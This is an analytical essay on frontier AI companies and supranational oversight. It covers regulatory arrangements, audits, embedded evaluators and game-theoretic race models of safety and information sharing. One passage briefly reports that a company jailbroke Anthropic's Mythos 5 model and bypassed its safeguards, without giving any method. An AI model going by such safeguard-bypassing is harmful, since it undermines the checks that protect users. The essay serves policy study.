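# Would frontier AI companies accept supranational oversight, and what does competition do to their willingness to share information?

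## What supranational oversight would ask of an AI company

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Under supranational oversight, a body above the nation state would monitor these companies or make rules for them, and its decisions would bind them directly. The European Commission has powers of this kind under the European Union's AI Act, for models on the European market, but no body has them worldwide. Several company leaders have called for international supervision or a coordinated slowdown, usually adding that their own firm cannot stop while its rivals carry on. Proposals with the same name differ greatly in what kind of body would supervise a company and how much of the company's work it could inspect or control, so what a leader is agreeing to depends on the proposal.

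### The companies and the money

A few companies, most of them American, develop most of the world's frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind) make the strongest commercially available models. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's company xAI, also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral AI. Computing power is just as concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A world regulator would have little to inspect without the US government's consent, and if China did not take part, American companies would face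 rivals that were not bound by the rules.

The commercial pressure is clearest in Anthropic's accounts, which the company has had to publish because it is preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term contracts. According to a later filing, covered in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion, so the commitments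 equal roughly eleven years of sales at October's pace.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies buy this much capacity because they expect their models to keep improving and selling, and they must still pay rent on their data centres during a six-month delay.

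These figures don't apply directly to other companies. Google and Meta have advertising businesses that could support them through a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. That duty gives its directors some room to give up revenue for safety, though how much they would give up is uncertain.

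### Who can compel whom

Oversight can come from four kinds of arrangement, which can be distinguished by who can force whom to do something.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Whom it can compel | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry self-regulation | The companies, sometimes with a government's encouragement | Nobody; a company can walk away | The White House accord of September 2026 |
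| National regulation | One state | Companies within that state's reach | US export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| Intergovernmental body | States, by agreement among themselves | At most, member governments, which must then act on their companies | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Supranational body | An authority above the state | Companies, directly | The European Commission under the AI Act |

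The White House accord shows how easily self-regulation can look like something stronger. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed it, and a government task force under the director of national intelligence follows up on it. But the pledges are voluntary, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about earlier promises of this sort, objecting that under voluntary transparency companies disclose only what they choose to. That is true by definition, but it leaves open how much the companies would choose to disclose.

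National compulsion works differently and can be abrupt. In June 2026 another company said it had jailbroken Anthropic's model Mythos 5, bypassing its safeguards. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the US administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. The Commerce Department then put Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5 under export controls, which covered every foreign location and every foreign national inside the United States. Those foreign nationals included some of Anthropic's own staff, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls about three weeks after imposing them.

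Most of what people call "international AI governance" belongs in the third row of the table or has yet to reach it. Tanner and colleagues report that all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and that 29 countries have signed an agreement to set up a China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. The first is a forum for discussion and the second a platform for cooperation between countries; neither carries out inspections. More ambitious designs exist on paper. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out four separate institutions: national regulation, an International AI Agency, an agreement to track AI chips, and a US-led allied partnership to carry out the largest training runs. All four are meant to reassure governments about one another's AI, and companies are what the governments need reassurance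 about.

A chief executive who endorses "an IAEA for AI" is endorsing an intergovernmental body, under which the company would normally still answer to its own government. Agreeing to take binding orders from an authority above that government would be a much larger concession.

### From published reports to limits on speed

The mildest demand an overseer might make is for published reports. A developer publishes its safety framework (its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a set threshold) and test results for each model. The company does the measuring and writing itself, but some of this can still be informative. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides up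 its computing power.

Incident reporting rules require a company to tell an authority when something goes wrong, so the company can't choose when to disclose it. A bill before the US House would combine this duty with transparency rules and outside audits. It was one of eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026, none of which had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

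Model testing gives outsiders access to a company's models. The UK's AI Security Institute has published research based on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

A third-party audit covers more than a test does, because the auditor examines the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort such audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second level uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception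 by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An international body that refused to take a company's word for anything important would therefore be asking for an audit that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

Resident inspectors, or embedded evaluators, have continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside companies with or without the companies' consent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of three current bills. The evaluators' daily work might look similar under both arrangements, but a company could end only the voluntary one.

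Requiring approval before release would let the overseer block a model as well as examine it. The MONITOR Act, another of the three bills, would require this approval for advanced models. American companies may already face something similar. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government access to models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the resulting system as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. It is hard to say which description is right because the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Approval before training would be stricter still, since a company would have to disclose its plans before it had a model.

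The most demanding measure is pacing, which means deliberately holding back AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or what goes into making a model. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues regard as its biggest problem.

The order is rough because it mixes how much outsiders can see with how much they can stop. An approval regime based on a short test might expose less of a company's business than a candid published report. The same demand can also appear in more than one of the four arrangements. Even pacing could be voluntary. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt common capability limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set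 milestone.

### What a rival could learn

Each of these demands requires a company to share information, and companies value some kinds of information more than others. Safety information is what a developer knows about its models' dangers and failures, its tests and its safeguards. Capability information is what it knows about how capable its models are, how it made them and what is coming next. Warning rivals about a new way of tricking models into misbehaving does the sender little competitive harm, because the warning helps them protect their models but doesn't win them customers, though it can bring the sender serious embarrassment or lawsuits. Sharing a training method does more competitive harm, because a rival can use it to build a better product.

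Pachocki's proposal relied on a measure that sits firmly on the capability side. Pretraining loss is a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. For each successive word or word-fragment, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next fragment | text so far)

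Researchers often convert the loss, L, to perplexity, which is e raised to the power L; lower values are better. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely continuations.

Loss tends to fall predictably as developers add computing power, so a rival who knows both a model's loss and the computing power behind it can estimate how good the maker's data and algorithms are. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes loss curves as among the leading laboratories' most closely guarded secrets, for much this reason.

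Pachocki nevertheless published OpenAI's curve with his proposal. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. At almost the same time, another Anthropic co-founder disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which provides part of the other information needed for the calculation. 机器之心 noticed that Anthropic's charts also included three unreleased models, the newest well ahead of any model the company was selling. Both developers had disclosed capability information to support a safety proposal. However, they chose what to show and when, and a curve that places a company near the front is relatively easy to publish.

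The two kinds of information also overlap. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a well-defended computer network. A high score would warn a regulator, but it would also show competitors how strong the model is. Disclosures about safety thresholds can do the same. Rijo reported that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A rival could learn from that how well Anthropic's models do research.

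The best-documented case comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers of the redacted text cannot check whether that was the company's motive. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

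Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. They propose that auditors see the details and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. This resembles managed access, used in other fields of inspection, which lets an inspector check a particular point while the owner shields unrelated secrets. Managed access works well when the secrets are unrelated to what is being inspected, but in the METR case the secret was itself under examination. An international inspectorate would repeatedly face the same difficulty, with the added worry that some of its inspectors might come from a rival's home country.

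### Three tests of acceptance

A company can "accept" oversight in three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The easiest form of acceptance is for an executive to endorse an idea in an essay or before a parliament, often on condition that competitors do the same. The company gives up almost nothing and may earn some goodwill, although critics can quote the statement later. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators remains at this stage until the evaluators have access.

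The value of a company's signature depends on the terms of the agreement. The White House accord contained four commitments and at first no dates. In December the six signers agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. As Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no audit followed.

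The third test is whether the company complies when doing so hurts its business, for example by delaying a release, reducing sales or disclosing something a rival could use. The test also requires that the company could have avoided complying, because obeying an order under threat of prosecution is evidence of the state's power more than of the company's willingness. Even binding rules usually leave a choice, though, since a company can go to court, do the bare minimum or withdraw from the market.

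By this standard the METR assessment is a mixed result. Anthropic let outsiders in and let them publish their main conclusions about risk, but not evidence that might help competitors. Its refusal to pause the June release, if the official's account is right, is a clearer failure. But the request was for Anthropic alone to hold back a product while its rivals kept selling theirs, so the refusal is poor evidence of how it would treat a rule that bound them all.

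## What models of rivalry predict about safety and sharing

Anthropic reportedly refused to pause its June release. It may have wanted to keep selling regardless of what its rivals did, or it may have been willing to wait if they waited too. These are different games in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and an overseer would need different tools for each. A small numerical example shows the boundary between them.

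### A race between two firms

In a simple model, two firms race to build a powerful AI system. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or hasty. A hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, and firms that make the same choice each win half the time. The winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing. The winner's system causes a disaster 5% of the time if the winner was careful and 25% of the time if it was hasty. A disaster destroys the prize, and both firms lose a further amount L.

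If both firms are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of keeping the prize if it wins, so its expected prize is 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. Each also faces a 5% chance of losing L. If one firm hurries while the other is careful, the hasty firm's expected prize is 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60, and the chance of a disaster is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 5% = 21%. The same steps give the rest of the table, which lists a firm's expected results from each choice.

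| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 19 − 0.21L |
| Firm is hasty | 60 − 0.21L | 37.5 − 0.25L |

Against a careful rival, haste adds 12.5 to the expected prize and 16 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Care is the better choice only if 0.16L is more than 12.5, which means L must be above about 78. Against a hasty rival, care reduces the expected prize by 18.5 and lowers the risk by only four percentage points, because the hasty rival will probably win anyway. Care is then the better choice only if 0.04L is more than 18.5, which means L must be above about 462.

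When L is below 78, a firm does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. With L at 50, for example, two hasty firms can expect 25 each and two careful firms 45 each, yet either careful firm could expect 49.5 if it alone switched to haste. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but both end up worse off than if neither had. When L is above 462, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

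When L is in between, each firm's best choice is to do what its rival does. With L at 200, two careful firms each expect to gain 37.5, and two hasty firms each expect to lose 12.5. But a hasty firm that turned careful on its own would expect to lose 23, so it stays hasty. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone.

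Whether a firm should be careful depends partly on p, the probability that its rival is careful. At L = 200, care is worth 37.5p − 23(1 − p) and haste is worth 18p − 12.5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.35, so a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 35% likely to be careful. This threshold is about 81% at L = 100 and about 15% at L = 300.

These thresholds depend strongly on how dangerous a firm believes haste to be. If it puts a hasty winner's risk at 10% instead of 25%, the lower threshold rises from 78 to about 612 and the upper one from 462 to 2,600. With L at 200, that firm would hurry even if it trusted its rival completely. Two companies with the same commercial stakes could therefore be playing different games because they read the evidence about danger differently. Convincing safety evidence can change which game a company is in, so there is a reason to share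 it that doesn't depend on trust.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It disputes the assumption, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. That objection carries weight in the assurance range, where a firm that visibly hurries lowers its rival's p, but not in the dilemma range, where the rival would hurry anyway.

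### What checking can achieve

Verification means checking that a party does what it agreed to do, rather than taking its word for it. In the assurance range, verification can be enough by itself. If an inspector raises each firm's confidence above the threshold, each firm will want to take care, so the inspector doesn't need to threaten anyone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspector would also need to penalize cheating, because a firm that learns its rival is careful still gains by cheating. At L = 50 that gain is 4.5, so the expected fine must be larger than 4.5. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the fine itself must exceed 9.

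The prospect of future rounds can deter haste as a fine would. Suppose the two firms keep meeting in the same contest, and each responds to detected haste by being hasty in every later round. A firm that cheats then gains 4.5 once and loses 20 in each later round, so staying careful is worthwhile if the firm values the next round at 18% or more of the current one. That is a low threshold, but it assumes that firms detect cheating promptly and that winning one round doesn't end the contest for good.

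Safety also depends on who bears the losses from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary model of an AI race, assumes that only players who ignore safety bear the risk. If only the firm that caused a disaster bore the losses in the worked example, the lower threshold would barely move, to about 71, but the upper one would fall from 462 to about 161. A firm facing a hasty rival would then have a much stronger reason to stay careful. Liability rules that make the firm at fault bear the losses could therefore partly replace an inspectorate.

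*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The worked example shows how this can happen. If a firm's own caution made no difference to the chance of disaster, L would appear equally on both sides of its comparison and cancel out, so there would be no upper threshold. A big enough danger will therefore restrain everyone only if one company's care noticeably lowers the shared risk.

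### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for any number of teams and any degree of caution. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When μ is large, capability counts for more than cutting corners.

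In the simplest case no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

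Enmity (e) and the L of the worked example describe the same preference, with e = 100/(100 + L). A loss of 200 corresponds to an enmity of one third. A team can therefore have high enmity without malice, if it would lose little beyond the prize in a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Some sample values produce these chances of disaster:

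| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages are useful for comparing rows and columns, but they are not forecasts, since μ and e have no agreed real-world values. More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

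*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the number of firms has a similar effect through a different mechanism. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them, a position much like that of the two hasty firms at L = 200.

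*Racing to the Precipice* reaches the surprising result that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is fairly common. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weak too. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters a lot, as in the last row. With less enmity, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the third row.

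This looks like an argument against telling rivals anything about one's models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that it depends on an assumption: that the team with the higher score always wins. Their model has two states competing over a dangerous military technology. State i has a net performance k, its capability minus its safety effort, and wins with probability

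exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the stronger state becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Decisiveness (m) is the degree to which performance, rather than luck, determines who wins. In the case they plot, public knowledge goes from safer to more dangerous at about m = 6. At that value, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

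### When disclosing capabilities calms a race

When rivals learn that their capabilities are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners on safety and the leader has room to be careful. When they learn that they are close, both have reason to hurry, and the more decisive the race, the stronger that reason is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The United States learned from the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind, and it stepped up its own satellite programme. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states know how far behind the nuclear powers they are and don't try to catch up. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its neighbours.

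The fourth case is the most useful for AI because it involves boasting. In the late 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed without proof that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An unverified claim to be ahead can thus frighten a rival, as disclosure can, without giving it the accurate information that would calm it.

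These cases fit the model, but its developers chose them to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. The treaty, for instance, also offers its members civilian nuclear technology and exposes violators to retaliation.

Risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids using a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wide gap between rivals lowers risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A desperate laggard is dangerous even when it knows how far behind it is.

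The prediction is uncomfortable for frontier developers because several of them are close together and the fairly predictable returns to computing power suggest a decisive race. On this reasoning, OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss curve would discourage a company that found itself far behind and spur on one that found itself level. But this is not an argument against sharing *safety* information. Both models deal with companies learning how capable a rival is, whereas evidence of how careful a rival is helps in an assurance game.

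### Hidden models and delayed detection

In the models described so far, each firm chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, anywhere between 0 (a full stop) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

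They too find three ranges, depending on how hazardous a race would be. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. When it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing, but racing at every stage is also an equilibrium. The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two firms give up by slowing down together, and the upper one is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

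In one numerical case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is set at 0.9. A firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces as well, both are permanently safe. If the rival races regardless, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 had it raced from the start. Even this loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race if it expects the rival not to pace in return.

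Concealment makes pacing harder. Companies run models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months while its rival paces will be three months of full-speed work ahead when the rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to do this.

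This is consistent with the warning about revealing capabilities to a close rival, though the two seem to conflict, because the firms here have an agreement or shared expectation to keep to. Each firm can use news of a rival's capability to check whether the rival is still pacing, and the prospect of discovery deters cheating. Without an agreement or shared expectation, firms learn only how close the race is. That favours settling on a limit before exchanging figures.

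Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less willing to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms decides when to stop for good and learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Neither can be sure that its rival would ever stop. When the delay is short, a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmation, so each is tempted to let the other stop first.

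In the paper's numerical example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes slightly more than 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together. With delays between about 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, a firm can stop first and rely on a willing rival to notice and follow. Monitoring that only partly shortens the delay could therefore be worse than slow monitoring. An overseer could remove the temptation to wait by ordering both firms to stop on the same date and penalising whichever was late, but it would need powers beyond monitoring to do this.

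### Why firms keep warnings to themselves

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four of them correspond to the four outcomes in the worked example, and the fifth is trust.

| Condition | Meaning | Worked example at L = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
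| High trust | The rival will probably reciprocate | p must be above 35% |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 37.5 each |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | −23 for the careful firm |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains little | 18 for the hasty firm |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both are hasty | −12.5 each |

The conditions can partly substitute for one another. If the careful firm's expected loss fell from 23 to 18, the trust needed would fall from 35% to 22%. A promise that lapses if a rival breaks its promise might reduce the loss, as might a government contract reserved for companies that pass an audit.

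Askell and colleagues propose correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to oversight and rewarding companies that follow safety standards. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI adds that companies can build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, which they could do without revealing how their models work. However, spending is a weak guide to how careful a company will be under pressure.

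The question of whether AI companies would share even their warnings has a close parallel in computer security, which economists have studied. The US government encouraged firms to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers to exchange news of attacks and defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists reasons why firms hold back. They fear legal trouble, they worry that news of an attack will hurt sales or the share price, and their competitors can use the shared information without contributing any of their own, which economists call free riding.

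*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) examines how free riding also affects what firms spend on their own security. Shared information lets each firm get more security from the same budget, but a firm that expects useful warnings from others may cut its budget. If every firm does this, there are fewer discoveries to share, and security can fall short of what the exchange was meant to achieve.

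*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, by Gal-Or and Ghose, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes. Frontier AI models are fairly close substitutes, so fierce competition need not by itself prevent companies from exchanging warnings.

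A major AI disaster could hurt every developer, so each company has a reason to share information that would make its rivals safer. A hacked retailer lacks that reason, and may even gain customers if a competitor is breached. Suppose both firms in the worked example are hasty, with L at 200, and one finds a technique that cuts its own disaster risk from 25% to 10%. If it keeps the technique to itself, its expected payoff is 10. If it gives the technique to its rival for nothing, its expected payoff rises to 25, because the rival is less likely to cause a disaster that ruins them both. Each firm would still prefer that the other pay for the research.

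Sharing a safety technique can raise the chance of a disaster, because once both firms have it, haste is so much safer that each prefers it whatever the other does. The chance falls from 25% to 10% if the two firms had been racing, but rises from 5% to 10% if they had trusted each other to be careful. Sharing safety research is therefore most clearly beneficial among companies that are already racing. Careful companies that share it may also need to agree not to use the added safety to move faster.

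### A first disclosure that costs little

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that each AI company can slow itself down but "none can slow the others". It proposes a first step that a company could take alone. The company would publish a map of who inside it can stop a project, and a summary record of important decisions with a named owner for each. For every new generation of models, it would also publish how long the models took to build and how long an independent team took to check them. It would also state which checks must be finished before the next big step. Contracts giving outsiders the power to stop something would come later, followed by laws.

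Their starting claim is right that a company can't command its rivals, but too strong about whether it can influence them. In a prisoner's dilemma, one firm's restraint doesn't slow the other, but in an assurance game it can, if the other firm sees the restraint and believes it will last. A unilateral step such as OpenAI's training pause in 2026 can therefore be useless or valuable depending on the game, and the company may not know which game it is in.

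The proposal is attractive mainly because it is meant to show how a company is governed without revealing what its models can do. That is plausible for the map and most of the decision record, but the build time counts as capability information under the definitions used here. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it measured in stages from the first training run to readiness for release, and a competitor could use those figures to estimate how fast the company works and when its next model is due. Publishing only the checking time would reveal less.

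The ease of disclosure is also a weakness, because a hasty company can publish the same disclosure as a careful one. Suppose a company thinks its rival is 30% likely to be careful, just short of the 35% needed at L = 200. If careful and hasty companies are equally likely to publish, publication doesn't change the estimate. If 90% of careful companies and 60% of hasty ones would publish, seeing the rival publish raises the estimate to 39%, enough to change the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to make imitation harder by asking for a named person, a date, a measurable number and a stop that someone has used or tested. A tested stop is the hardest of these to fake, because someone has to halt a real project or let outsiders watch a drill.

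They also draw on fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and find that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging, but the list covers only mechanisms that caught on, so it can't show how often one party acted first and nobody followed. They don't expect publication alone to restrain anyone, and they leave binding limits to the contract stage because a limit on only the first company would put it at a disadvantage.

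### What the models leave out

The most doubtful assumption is that only one company wins the prize. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research. They confine their analysis to cases where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage is small, companies gain less by rushing, and the case for caution is easier to make than the worked example suggests.

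Whether risk restrains firms depends on its kind as well as its size. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing AI further, so stopping ends it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, because the existing systems remain in use. A high but steady level of this risk doesn't restrain the firms, and it can even prolong the race, since firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect.

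Real companies are also less unified than the players in these games. Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that companies seek only profit, but they don't believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Staff who threaten to leave, or directors with a legal duty to the public, may give a company a higher effective L than its finances alone would. Limited liability lowers L, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage a disaster does to everyone else.

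Governments are mostly missing from these race models too. The firms in them can agree to slow down together without anyone's permission. In practice, competition law may forbid such an agreement, and a state that wants its own companies to win may discourage it. The models also do little to account for inspectors' mistakes. An inspector who wrongly reported that a careful firm was rushing could set off the race that inspection was meant to prevent.

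The hardest quantities to observe are L and the company's own estimate of how dangerous it is to rush. A company in the assurance range has every reason to say that it would slow down if its rivals did, but so does a company in the dilemma range, because saying so might persuade a rival to slow down first.

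## What company leaders and staff say they would accept

A company's promise to slow down if its rivals do reveals little about its sincerity, but the conditions show who else would have to act and whether anyone could verify it. In 2026, some leaders stated their conditions fairly precisely, and a few made unconditional offers.

As early as May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then among OpenAI's leaders, called for something like an International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict what developers could deploy. According to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted to reserve such rules for systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". No product at the time was close to that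 powerful, so supporting the agency required no sacrifice from OpenAI in the short run.

By 2026 the same companies were discussing models that they had already built or were about to train. These are the main offers and the conditions that came with them:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Offer | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI | Help to develop tools for pacing | The US government leads the work |
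| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | None |
| September | Dario Amodei | Common safety standards and limits on speed | Other developers in democratic countries take part, with government support |
| September | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slowing down alone | None stated |
| November | Altman and Brockman, OpenAI | Limits on how capable superintelligence becomes | All frontier developers share the limits |
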